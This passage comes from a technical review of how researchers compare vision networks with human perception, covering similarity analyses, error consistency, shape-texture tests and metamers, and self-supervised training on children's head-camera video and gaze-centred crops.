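The same problem affects comparisons with the brain. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, 2021) compared nine network designs with brain scans of people looking at 62 pictures. After the networks were trained and fitted to the scans, all nine predicted brain responses equally well. The researchers suggest comparing unfitted models to test whether visual experience explains which features the brain uses. That is very close to the question here, so the unfitted score should be the main result and the fitted score a supplement.

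### Comparing whole similarity structures

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), we list the distances between all pairs of pictures in the model's representation, make the same list for people, and correlate the two. For the 1,854 THINGS pictures, each list has about 1.7 million entries. Nobody has asked people for that many distances, so researchers estimate them from the odd-one-out answers.

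A model can get a good correlation from broad categories alone. If it separates animals from vehicles, many of the distances will be roughly right, even if it places dogs no closer to wolves than to geese.

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used a test that is harder to pass this way. If two unlabeled maps of the same cities agree in enough detail, we can match their dots using only the distances between them. Similarly, the method searches for the pairing of human and model objects that makes the two sets of distances agree best, then counts how many objects it has paired with themselves.

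RSA scores differed little between types of training. Correlations were around 0.4 for label-trained networks and most self-supervised networks, and around 0.5 for CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The matching test showed much clearer differences. Several CLIP models matched about 20% of the objects and some label-trained networks about 10%, but no self-supervised network beat chance, which is about 0.05%. Still, the self-supervised networks that learned by comparing views formed clusters resembling broad human categories about as well as the label-trained networks did.

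Takahashi and colleagues think language supplies the finer structure. Their best evidence comes from self-supervised networks that received further training with labels on the same ImageNet photographs. The matching rate for some of these networks rose from chance to about 10%, so the photographs alone can't explain the gain. However, the search for a pairing often stops at a poor one. Many networks trained with labels or captions also scored at chance on the pairing with the smallest overall mismatch, and reached about 10% only when the researchers picked the most accurate pairing from 500 attempts. A high matching rate is therefore stronger evidence than a low one.

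### Predicting brain responses, and what scale does

Researchers can also test whether a model predicts brain activity. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used recordings from monkeys looking at 2,560 pictures. For each recording site, they fitted a linear regression from a network's activity to that site's response on 90% of the pictures and tested it on the rest. This regression is another flexible mapping, with the weakness described above. A network's design can also account for much of its score, since some convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, scored well before any training.

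They trained more than 600 networks with different amounts of data and computing power. The neural score levelled off, and their fitted curve approaches 0.48 out of 1. Behavioural agreement kept rising, along the curve

$$S = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. The curve approaches a perfect score, but extremely slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation, because $2^{1/0.06}$ is about 104,000.

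This does not necessarily conflict with Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that size made no difference, because the two tests measure different behaviour. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted a classifier to each network, then measured which objects networks and primates confuse when identifying 240 pictures. Networks' naming errors could become more human-like with scale even if the way they group objects stays the same. Both projects found that training data matters more than the number of parameters.

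The neural trend also depends on the measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares the evidence for each image's decision in networks and monkeys. By this measure, networks were less similar to monkeys than monkeys were to each other, and their similarity to monkeys fell as their ImageNet accuracy rose.

### Consistency of errors

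Two observers can each be right on 75% of pictures and fail on completely different ones. Error consistency, set out in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), measures whether they fail on the same pictures. By chance, these two would both be right on $0.75^2$ of the pictures and both wrong on $0.25^2$, which adds up to 62.5%. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 70%, the score is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} = 0.20$$

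A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, a score of 0.20 is what we would see if one copied a fifth of the other's answers and gave the rest independently. In *LAION-C* (2025), scores between people and large vision models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

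Small differences between such scores mean little. Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to an earlier comparison of 52 networks with people. People were still more consistent with each other than with the networks, but each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with pictures hard enough that accuracy is around 75%. Very easy pictures produce too few errors to compare, and if only one observer is always right, the score is zero whatever the other does.

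The measure also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person mistakes a blurred dog for a wolf and a model mistakes it for a sofa, this counts as agreement because both are wrong.

### Shape and texture choices

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, while standard convolutional networks mostly used texture. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), the test has 1,280 pictures in 16 categories, and the score is the percentage of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture. A model that gave 30 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 60 that matched neither would score 75%.

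Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test biases the results for both networks and people. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which pushes networks towards texture, and people answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have pushed them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

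Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reached the opposite conclusion. Shuffling may destroy more of the information that distinguishes categories than blurring does, so they replaced shuffling with a smooth warp. They then compared warped and blurred pictures that they estimated had lost similar amounts of this information. All five convolutional networks did worse on the blurred pictures, which lacked texture, than on the warped ones, which lacked shape.

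These results don't strictly contradict the original test, because a network may prefer texture when the two cues conflict and still need shape to recognise ordinary pictures. But they differ enough to show that the conclusion can depend heavily on details of the test. None of these tests measures whether a model groups related things, such as dogs and wolves.

### Model metamers

All the tests so far use pictures that a researcher chose. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead generated pictures from a model's activity. They recorded a network's activity at one layer in response to a photograph, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity. The resulting picture, called a model metamer, is equivalent to the photograph for the network from that layer onwards.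 They then asked people which of 16 categories the metamer belonged to.

Metamers test invariance directly, because people should recognise a network's metamers if it ignores only what people ignore. People usually recognised metamers from early layers, but recognition fell almost to chance for late layers, where many of the pictures looked like noise. People also had trouble recognising metamers from four self-supervised networks, even though view matching trains these networks specifically to be invariant.

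Much of the problem seems specific to each network, since other networks also failed to recognise metamers that people couldn't. Training on images with tiny changes designed to fool the network helped, but late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than photographs. Training on images altered to discourage reliance on texture made no improvement. It was hard to predict which networks would do well from their scores for predicting brain responses.

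A model can pass this test without having learned any concepts. For example, a model that copied its input would produce recognisable metamers. Failing is more informative because it reveals an invariance that people lack. However, it doesn't show that the model groups ordinary photographs wrongly.

### Measures to report together

For two copies of a model trained on different views, a reasonable set of measures would be:

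- **Odd-one-out accuracy without fitting**, alongside chance and the human ceiling, with separate scores for different kinds of concept.
- **Odd-one-out accuracy after fitting**, using the same human answers and left-out objects for both models.
- **RSA and the object-matching rate**, to separate broad agreement from detailed agreement.
- **Error consistency** on at least 1,000 pictures, with each observer's accuracy and a confidence interval.
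- **Shape and texture tests** of both preference and reliance, with the amount of damage matched.
- **Human recognition of metamers** from early and late layers.
- **Prediction of brain responses**, with an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

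## Training on video from children's head cameras

The most direct way to give a model human-like images is to train it on recordings of what people see. Psychologists were putting small cameras on toddlers' heads in the 2000s, and since 2020 researchers have trained self-supervised models on the footage. A head camera shows roughly what the wearer faces, but not which part of the scene they are looking at.

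Researchers who train on this footage can change the images, the view scheme or both. Most have changed only the images, taking frames from a child's camera and then cropping and recolouring each one as they would a web photograph. We can learn from their results how good a child's images are as training material, but not much about the toddler's rule that whatever stays in her hands is one thing.

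### The footage

Most of the work uses two collections of video from children, SAYCam and BabyView. Ego4D, a collection from adults, serves as a comparison.

| | SAYCam | BabyView (first release) | Ego4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearers | 3 children | 31 children | 931 adults |
| Hours | About 470 | 868 | 3,670 |
| Ages | 6 to 32 months | 5 to 37 months | Adult |
| Frame size in pixels | 640 × 480 | 720 × 1,280 | Shorter side from 720 to 1,920 |

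The SAYCam families recorded for one or two hours a week over about two years. In *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) list SAYCam's drawbacks. Many frames are blurred or carry a printed time stamp, and the camera's narrow vertical view cuts off the child's hands and whatever she is holding. The loss of handled objects matters most here, because they should in theory be the best natural source of views for learning object identity. All three children were also the first-born children of academics.

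Long and colleagues designed BabyView to fix these problems. They mounted a GoPro camera vertically on a child's safety helmet, where it covers 100° from top to bottom and 75° from side to side. It can capture an adult's face and the toy in the child's hands at the same time. The camera also has a gyroscope and an accelerometer, so researchers can estimate how the child's head moved. Long and colleagues think this information could make learning more efficient, but they trained their own models on the pictures alone.

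The BabyView families are not typical either. In 24 of the 31, at least one parent had a graduate degree, and the average income among those who reported it was about $232,000. Most lived in California. Parents choose when to record, and they leave out private moments such as bath time.

Researchers get both collections of children's video through Databrary, a repository for developmental research, and need authorisation to use them. BabyView's terms forbid researchers to identify the families or pass the videos on. Families can withdraw any part of a recording within six months of making it.

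The BabyView project's website lists 894 hours of video in the first release and 1,428 in the second, and gives a goal of 4,000 hours, about one year of a child's waking life. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a 2026 release with 2,701 hours from 51 children. The collection has many short samples of childhood but no long record of any one child. In the English-language part, no child contributed more than 192 hours, about 5% of a waking year.

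Two other recent projects are less suitable for this purpose. Suffo, Martin and colleagues (2026) recorded 109 hours from 62 children aged three to five for *ChildLens*, but the children wore the camera in a vest. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes about 1.18 million hours of recordings from 15 homes with 17 infants. Each home recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. The total therefore implies about six simultaneous streams per home, so most of the recordings can't be from an infant's own view.

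### What vision models learned

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained separate models on each SAYCam child's video. They changed the view scheme by cutting the video into 288-second episodes and training a network to identify which episode a frame came from. This requires the network to represent frames from the same episode similarly, so any two of them count as views of the same thing, even if they are minutes apart.

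They tested the network with linear probes on 26 kinds of thing in the home of one child, known as S, and on videos of toys turning and moving. It did better than two contrastive models, one that matched altered copies of a single frame and one that matched each frame with its immediate neighbours. In some tests it also beat a network trained on ImageNet. The best version still used recoloured frames, but recolouring made only a small difference.

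Longer episodes worked better, up to about five minutes. A child often spends that long in one room with the same few toys and sees them from several sides. The room also stays the same across the episode, so we expect the model to learn a lot about rooms, as in the earlier example with whole frames. Orhan and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture led the model to choose "cat", and the area was usually larger than the cat.

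Recognizing the room would help on the test from S's home, since a crib is usually in the same bedroom. The toy videos are better evidence that the model learned about objects, because they come from elsewhere and the harder version of the test used toys that weren't in the classifier's training data.

Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, used larger models and a much wider set of tests. Their best method was DINO, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of one frame. They returned to the software's scheme for making these copies and applied it to a child's images. They tested each model on nine tasks, seven in classification and two in finding the outlines of objects, and reported its score as a percentage of the score of the same design trained on all of ImageNet.

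| Training images | Average relative score |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 100% |
| Kinetics (short YouTube clips), 200 hours | 74.5% |
| All three SAYCam children, 472 hours | 70.2% |
| Child S, 194 hours | 69.7% |
| A random tenth of ImageNet | 69.7% |
| Ego4D, 200 hours | 65.6% |
| None (untrained network) | 18.6% |

Training on the child's footage worked much better than no training, which is impressive given that the footage amounts to only a few weeks of seeing. But these results don't show that a child's viewpoint is better to learn from than other video. The models trained on S, Ego4D and Kinetics had similar scores, and they shared the same design, training method and approximate amount of video. The standard errors, which reflect how much scores vary between tasks, are 6 to 8 points. Adding the other two children's footage to S more than doubled the amount of video and raised the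 score by half a point.

Kinetics clips usually last less than ten seconds, so 200 hours of them show far more places and things than 200 hours recorded in one home. This variety probably explains the small advantage of training on Kinetics. Only one of the nine tasks used frames from a head camera, and the images in the other eight may have been more similar to web video, which would also have helped a model trained on Kinetics.

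The models trained on head-camera video were also more sensitive to backgrounds than the one trained on all of ImageNet. One of the nine tasks measures this with videos of 50 objects filmed against 11 backgrounds. The classifier is trained on six backgrounds and tested on the other five. A model that responded only to the background would score about 2%. The SAYCam models did much better than that, but worse than the ImageNet model. Models trained on small parts of ImageNet also focused less on objects, so the cause may be too few different backgrounds rather than anything specific to head cameras.

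Orhan and Lake found some signs of human-like grouping. When they averaged the representations of the pictures in each ImageNet class, the classes formed clusters such as dogs, birds, vehicles and clothing, although the model was trained without labels. They showed this in a two-dimensional plot but did not compare it with people's judgments. Networks can also get broad clusters like these right but the finer structure wrong, as Takahashi and colleagues found with the THINGS pictures.

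They also trained generative models to fill in the lower half of a picture. The model trained on S could usually continue an object's colour, texture and rough outline, but it was bad at details such as a dog's legs.

Long and colleagues then tested whether sharper video from more children would help. They trained DINOv2, a successor to DINO, from scratch on several collections. The table gives its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and its error in estimating how far away things are in photographs of rooms.

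| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.6% | 0.456 |
| Ego4D | 54.4% | 0.525 |
| SAYCam | 52.5% | 0.518 |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2% | 0.526 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 430 hours | 53.3% | 0.511 |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 868 hours | 53.3% | 0.505 |
| None (untrained network) | 1.4% | 0.886 |

Using the better camera or doubling the amount of BabyView video made almost no difference. Each video collection supplied several times as many frames as ImageNet has photographs, so the problem was not a shortage of images. Adult footage left a similar gap, so the problem seems to be ordinary first-person video, or what DINOv2 can learn from it.

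The last head-camera run closed 89% of the gap between an untrained network and an ImageNet-trained one on depth, compared with 68% on recognition. Video filmed by someone moving around a house may be better for learning the layout of rooms than for learning to identify the things in them.

### How much video would be enough

Long and colleagues also estimated how much head-camera video DINOv2 would need. They trained it on between 1% and 100% of a combined SAYCam and BabyView collection, added a final run with the rest of BabyView, and fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of hours:

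$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{hours})$$

The line reaches the accuracy of people, or of a model trained on ImageNet, only after more than ten million hours of video, which is more than 2,500 years at 4,000 waking hours a year.

This figure depends on several assumptions. The largest run used about 1,300 hours, so the line has to hold for more than 7,000 times as much video as anyone used to fit it. Small errors in the slope $b$ then become enormous. Suppose that accuracy is 53% at 1,300 hours and the target is 78%. If each tenfold increase in video adds 6 points, the model needs 19 million hours, but if it adds 8 points, the model needs only 1.7 million. (Both slopes are invented to show the effect.)

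The estimate also keeps the model, training method and image size fixed, although people normally use a larger model when they have more data. It assumes that new footage will be like the old, but video from ten thousand homes would be more varied than ten thousand times as much video from a few dozen homes. However, doubling the BabyView data left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 53.3%, so even a straight-line extrapolation may be optimistic for this model.

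Emin Orhan has published both a more pessimistic estimate and a far more optimistic one. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021), he estimated that models would need between a million and a billion years of visual experience to reach human-level accuracy on ImageNet, depending on the training method. In *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity* (2023), he estimated that 20,000 hours would be enough for roughly human-level accuracy. The abstract equates this to 2.3 years by counting every hour of the day, but it amounts to about five years of waking life.

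The 2023 estimate assumes that the model, the amount of video and the image size all grow together. Orhan had trained models with up to 633 million parameters on up to 5,000 hours of video, with images up to 476 pixels across. The estimate is for a model with about four times as many parameters (2.5 billion), trained on about four times as much video, with images twice as wide (952 pixels). This is a much shorter extrapolation than that of Long and colleagues.

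However, the two estimates measure different things. Long and colleagues used a linear probe on the frozen model. They point out that Orhan instead let the whole model continue learning from labelled ImageNet photographs, and that his video was not all first-person. His result therefore measures how good a starting point the video provides, while the frozen test comes closer to measuring what the model learned from the video itself. I would give the frozen test more weight for our question, although its figure of ten million hours is much too uncertain to take literally. A different learning method could also change the slope. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a model trained with one such method on BabyView and on 132 hours from a single child.

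ImageNet accuracy is also an odd target for a model of a child. Long and colleagues note that toddlers can't name all of its 1,000 categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its agreement with people's odd-one-out choices, so we can't infer from either estimate how much video a model needs to group things as people do.

### Adding what the child heard

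Children also hear people talk about what they see. A model can use this by treating a frame and the words spoken at that moment as a positive pair. In theory this is useful because the words and the image share only the object. Matching "Where's your cup?" to a picture of a cup doesn't require the model to encode the light, the angle or the kitchen wall. But this works only if the cup is in the frame when someone mentions it.

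In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on about 60 hours of video from child S, with 37,486 utterances and some 600,000 accompanying frames. They used an InfoNCE loss to teach the model to match each utterance to a frame recorded around the same time. They then gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures, and measured how often it chose the right one, which would be 25% of the time by guessing.

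Two later teams retrained this model to compare it with their own. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, got 57% accuracy on frames from S's home. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, got 70% using 15 categories that don't overlap. Their version was right 94% of the time for "car", "crib" and "computer", but only 26% for "foot" and 23% for "hand". Hands and feet appear in so many frames that the word may not help to pick out the right one.

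The model did much worse outside S's home. In Silva and colleagues' test, it scored 34% on photographs of isolated objects from 65 categories whose names it had learned. So it had learned to apply "ball" to the balls in one house, for example, but had learned little about balls in general. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) repeated the original experiment with the other two SAYCam children. Frank and colleagues describe the result as a replication, with accuracy that varied between children.

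Such a model might struggle because people often talk about things that are out of view, or because its vision is too poor to identify what the camera shows.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied the mismatch between speech and images. They used an existing image-and-text model to score how well each image matched its own words and how well it matched random words. They then measured the difference between the two sets of scores, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They also trained new models on each collection and tested them on two-choice questions, where guessing scores 50%. The accuracies here are for their contrastive model.

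| Training data | Match between words and pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% |
| Ego4D | 0.017 | 50.8% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% |

To test whether the mismatch was the cause, Lin and colleagues shuffled some of the captions among the photographs. Accuracy fell as they shuffled more, and reached chance when every caption was with the wrong photograph. But with three quarters of the captions shuffled, accuracy was still 61.2%, well above the BabyView model's. Mismatched speech lowers accuracy, but some of BabyView's disadvantage may come from its pictures or its shorter utterances, which average five words compared with ten for the captions.

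Frank and colleagues separated these possibilities more clearly by changing only the vision model and keeping BabyView's speech and frames the same. They froze the vision model before word learning began. One set of vision models had learned from about 1.7 billion web images, and another from 9.7 million BabyView frames. With the best web-trained vision model, the system chose the right picture 81.6% of the time in a four-choice test on 60 common objects. With vision trained on BabyView, it was above chance but far less accurate.

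The test pictures were web photographs, which might have favoured the web-trained vision. So Frank and colleagues made another test from frames of children's video, and the web-trained vision again scored higher. They also found that words referred to something visible in only about 10% of the training pairs. Training the best system on just those pairs raised its score to 88.8%. Both explanations therefore seem to be right.

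This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human-like views, because the web-trained models saw far more images. But it shows that recognition tests on clean pictures can miss large differences in how useful models' representations are. All the vision models could sort the 60 objects into categories almost perfectly when the researchers used averaged pictures of each category as a guide. They differed greatly only when they had to support word learning from cluttered rooms.

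When Lin and colleagues added training on speech or captions, their vision models usually gained little and often got worse at recognising objects. Takahashi and colleagues did find that labels made the fine structure of some networks more like people's, but ImageNet labels, unlike most of what a parent says, nearly always describe what is in view.

### Making the learner more like a child

Another objection is that the models don't learn the way children do. Vong and colleagues' model went through the same shuffled data up to 400 times, while a child lives through each day once and in order. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2025 that this kind of difference undermines any conclusion about children.

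Jiang and colleagues responded with BabyCL, which goes through child S's video once in chronological order. It divides the video into events of about three minutes and learns to group frames from the same event, match altered copies of frames, and match frames to speech. BabyCL scored 43% on the four-choice test, compared with 57% for the usual shuffled training. A simpler model that went through the video once without these additions scored 28%, close to chance. Another simple model that revisited past material as much as BabyCL did scored 36%.

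So a model can learn some words without hundreds of passes over the training data, but BabyCL still relies on a large memory, which can store the equivalent of 60% of the video for reuse during training. When Jiang and colleagues cut the memory to 12%, the score fell to 38%, barely above that of the simple model with replay. It is unclear whether seeing the images in order of age helps, because they did not compare BabyCL with the same system trained on the same video in another order.

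Silva and colleagues changed the model to pair speech with individual objects. Their system, BabyMind, divides each frame into regions that probably contain one object, follows those regions across nearby frames, and then matches the words to the best-fitting object. This is closer to the toddler's view scheme than cropping is, because it treats an object that persists over time as one object.

BabyMind scored 72.8%, against 70.2% for the model without objects. Scores improved most on words for small or partly hidden things, with "basket" rising from 29% to 42% and "foot" from 26% to 39%, but "ball" fell from 86% to 75%. The overall gain was measured from one training run on a test of 1,500 trials, which gives each score a sampling error of about 1.2 points. On photographs from outside the home, the gain was about one point or less. BabyMind also gets its regions from a separate segmentation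 tool, so its results don't show that a model could learn to find objects from the child's video alone.

Even the best of these systems learns on a different schedule from children. Frank and colleagues compared their models' scores with parents' reports of which words their children knew. The models learned some words from very little data and then improved gradually. At age one, children had more experience than the models but knew few of the words. They then learned very quickly during their second year.

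### Recognition or agreement with people

Most of these studies measured whether a model could recognise things or match them to words. Only two compared their models with people's judgments of meaning or similarity.

| Study | Main tests | Comparison with human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Orhan and colleagues | Recognising household things and toys | None |
| Orhan and Lake | Recognition and finding outlines | None |
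| Long and colleagues | Recognition, depth and finding outlines | None |
| Vong and colleagues | Matching words to pictures | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Matching words to pictures, recognition | None |
| Silva and colleagues | Matching words to pictures | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Matching words and sentences to pictures, recognition | Similarity to people's answers on DevBench |
| Frank and colleagues | Matching words to pictures | Relatedness of pairs of nouns |

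DevBench is a set of language tests for comparing models with children and adults. Lin and colleagues found that models trained on well-matched captions were more accurate than those trained on head-camera video, and their answers were also more similar to people's. This is evidence about how closely models agree with people, but it doesn't separate the effects of the images from those of the speech.

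Frank and colleagues compared how similar their model's representations of two nouns were with adults' judgments of how related the nouns were. The correlation was a modest 0.31, while a model trained only on the transcripts reached 0.45. The system that scored 0.31 used web-trained vision, so the result is little evidence of whether a child's images lead to human-like concepts. People may also judge two words, such as "cup" and "tea", to be related without thinking the things are similar.

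A better test would compare Orhan and Lake's models trained on video from child S, Ego4D and Kinetics, because they have the same design and training method and were trained on roughly the same amount of video. Giving all three the odd-one-out task, without first fitting them to human answers, would show whether any of the footage leads to more human-like groupings.

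## Selecting views by where the eyes point

A head camera records a whole room about equally sharply, but a child looking at a cup sees the cup in fine detail and most of the rest as a blur. In theory, crops that follow one object should be better training data than whole frames, so several research groups have cropped each video frame to a small square around the point where the wearer was looking and trained models on these squares.

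### How the eyes take in a scene

Light receptors are densest in the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, and become sparser towards the edge. The primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what we see, also gives the centre of gaze far more surface than the periphery. Biologists call this cortical magnification. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *FOVI*, use a standard formula for it:

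$$M(r) = \frac{1}{r + a}$$

Here $r$ is the angle from the centre of gaze in degrees, and $a$ is a constant. Adding up $M$ from the centre outwards gives the distance across the cortex, which is proportional to $\ln\frac{r+a}{a}$. If $a$ is 0.5, the innermost 2 degrees take up 57% of the distance from the centre to a point 8 degrees out, compared with 25% if there were no magnification.

Blauch and colleagues also estimate that if the primary visual cortex gave every part of the visual field as much space as it gives the centre, it would be about 1.2 metres long, or 25 times its actual length. They estimate that if it kept its actual size and we saw everything sharply, our visual field would be only 3 degrees wide.

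People get around this by moving their eyes. They make about three saccades (fast jumps from one point to another) every second, with a fixation after each. Even during a fixation, the eyes drift along an irregular path for a few hundred milliseconds at a time, and once or twice a second a tiny jump called a microsaccade interrupts the drift. *Scaling of Horizontal and Vertical Fixational Eye Movements* gives the size of microsaccades as 1 to 60 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), while *No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions* gives a maximum of 30. These small movements help stop the image from fading.

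### Fixations compared with random crops

A child's successive fixations on one cup are a lot like random crops of one photograph, except that the child chooses where to look. There are three other differences:

- A crop has a hard edge, while a fixation has blur that grows outwards, so the rim is still faintly visible when the child looks at the handle.
- Cropping software enlarges each rectangle to a standard size, so a cup can look bigger in one view than in the other. A saccade doesn't bring the cup any closer, although cortical magnification does enlarge whichever part is at the centre.
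- Nothing recolours the cup between fixations, so a model could match the views by colour alone.

In *On the use of Cortical Magnification and Saccades as Biological Proxies*, Wang, Mayo and colleagues (2021) tested whether imitations of the fovea could replace random cropping. They trained networks with Chen and colleagues' method on 100,000 small photographs from the STL-10 collection, then used a linear probe to sort other photographs into ten classes.

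| How the software chose and changed the part shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random crops | 79.7% |
| Magnification around a random point | 79.7% |
| Blur growing outwards from a random point, without crops | 37–39% |
| None (untrained network) | 39% |

The network learned nothing useful from blur alone. Blur left everything in the photograph in the same place, so the network could match two views of the same photograph almost perfectly without learning what they showed. Magnification worked because it shifts and stretches the picture. It worked best when it was in effect a warped crop, with each view covering only 5% to 35% of the photograph. Accuracy fell to 72.6% when views could cover all of it.

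Wang and colleagues also replaced the random points with points where a model predicted people would look, which raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Concentrating the views too tightly on the most eye-catching spots lowered accuracy, probably because the paired views became too similar.

These results show that fovea-like views can replace random crops, but the software still flipped and recoloured the pictures in every condition, so they don't show that a model could learn from fixations alone. The experiment also used still photographs, most of which have one main subject, so the gaze was unlikely to land on a different object.

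### When the eyes move to a different object

The main difficulty with pairing successive fixations is that the second may be on a different object. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2024) points out that this could happen often at three saccades a second.

For example, suppose that each saccade leaves the cup with probability 0.3, and that the eyes never return to it. Two views separated by three saccades, or about a second, both show the cup with probability

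$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34$$

About two thirds of such pairs would train the model to represent the cup and something else as similar. 70% of pairs would still be valid after one saccade, but only 4% after nine, or about three seconds. A researcher who wants valid pairs should therefore keep the gap short, but the views in those pairs also differ less, so the model learns less from them about how a cup can vary.

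The assumption that the eyes never return is pessimistic. If the eyes instead move between the cup and one spoon, switching with probability 0.3 at each saccade, there is a 0.53 probability that they are on the starting object after three saccades.

A learner could avoid some of these mistakes by using the brain's own signal that the eyes have moved. Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2020), in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions*, built a learning rule around this idea. Each layer of their network predicts its own next activity from its current activity, and a score $u$ measures how well the prediction fits. The loss is

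$$\max(0,\; 1 - y\,u)$$

where $y$ is $+1$ during a fixation and $-1$ after a saccade. Training therefore makes views from one fixation easy to predict from each other and pushes views on either side of a saccade apart. A saccade supplies the negative example, so the learner doesn't need to compare each view with thousands of stored ones.

On STL-10, a linear probe on this network reached 73.6% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for van den Oord and colleagues' method. Most of the gap came from training each layer separately, which Illing and colleagues did to imitate the brain more closely. Using one comparison at a time lowered accuracy by only about 1 point.

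However, their simulation treats every saccade as a jump to a new photograph. In the cup example, 70% of saccades stay on the cup, and after each of these the rule would make the representations of the handle and the rim less similar. The learner needs a way to tell these saccades from ones that land on a different object. Illing and colleagues suggest that the brain might combine the eye-movement signal with surprise, so that a saccade counts as a change only if the new view is unexpected. This might work well for an experienced learner, but one that doesn't yet know that cups have handles has little basis for expecting a handle. Saccade length might be a more useful cue early on, since short saccades are more likely to stay on the same object. The learner could also ignore pairs of views that span a saccade.

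### Training on predicted gaze

The largest test of gaze-centred views is Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025), in *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*. A revised and extended version is Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*. They used Ego4D, the collection of head-camera video from adults, and prepared the views as follows:

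1. They took five frames a second, each 540 pixels square, for a total of about 64 million.
2. They located the wearer's gaze in each frame. Ego4D has eye-tracking for only 45 of its 3,670 hours, so for the rest they used a model that had learned from those 45 hours to predict gaze.
3. They cut a square around the gaze point.
4. They paired it with a square from another moment in the same video, up to a few seconds away.
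5. They applied the usual random cropping, flipping and recolouring to both squares, and trained a network to match them with MoCo v3, a contrastive method that uses the InfoNCE loss.

The fifth step means that this experiment adds human-like selection to the software's scheme without replacing it.

The table shows the linear-probe accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, for different sizes of square, with up to three seconds between partners. Fine-grained tests measure whether the network can distinguish between similar categories, such as dog breeds or car models. Instance tests measure whether it can recognise one particular object from new angles or against new backgrounds.

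| Width of square in pixels | ImageNet | Fine-grained | Instance | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 43.5% | 30.0% | 61.4% | 38.6% |
| 224 | 49.6% | 38.4% | 67.0% | 43.0% |
| 336 | 50.6% | 37.9% | 67.6% | 43.5% |
| 448 | 49.7% | 36.0% | 67.2% | 43.8% |
| 540 (whole frame) | 49.0% | 33.8% | 64.7% | 44.3% |

Models trained on medium squares were best at recognising objects, while those trained on whole frames were best at recognising scenes. This fits the theory that cropping makes the background less stable across views, so models are less likely to represent it. In a separate test with altered photographs, models trained on medium squares relied less on the background and more on the object.

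Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 50.6% on ImageNet and from 33.8% to 37.9% on fine-grained recognition, averaged over five test sets. The fine-grained gain is less impressive than it looks, because over 60% of it comes from one set, of cat and dog breeds, where accuracy rose from 34.9% to 47.6%. The 34.9% for whole frames looks like an outlier, since squares 448 pixels wide, which cover about two thirds of the frame, scored 45.5%. The average gain on the other four sets was about 2 points.

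#### Whether the gaze point matters

Cropping the image might help regardless of where the crop is taken. To test this, Schaumlöffel and colleagues compared squares cropped around the point of gaze with squares cropped from the centre of the frame, both 224 pixels wide.

| Test | Whole frame | Centre square | Gaze square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object categories, including ImageNet | 46.3% | 46.6% | 46.9% |
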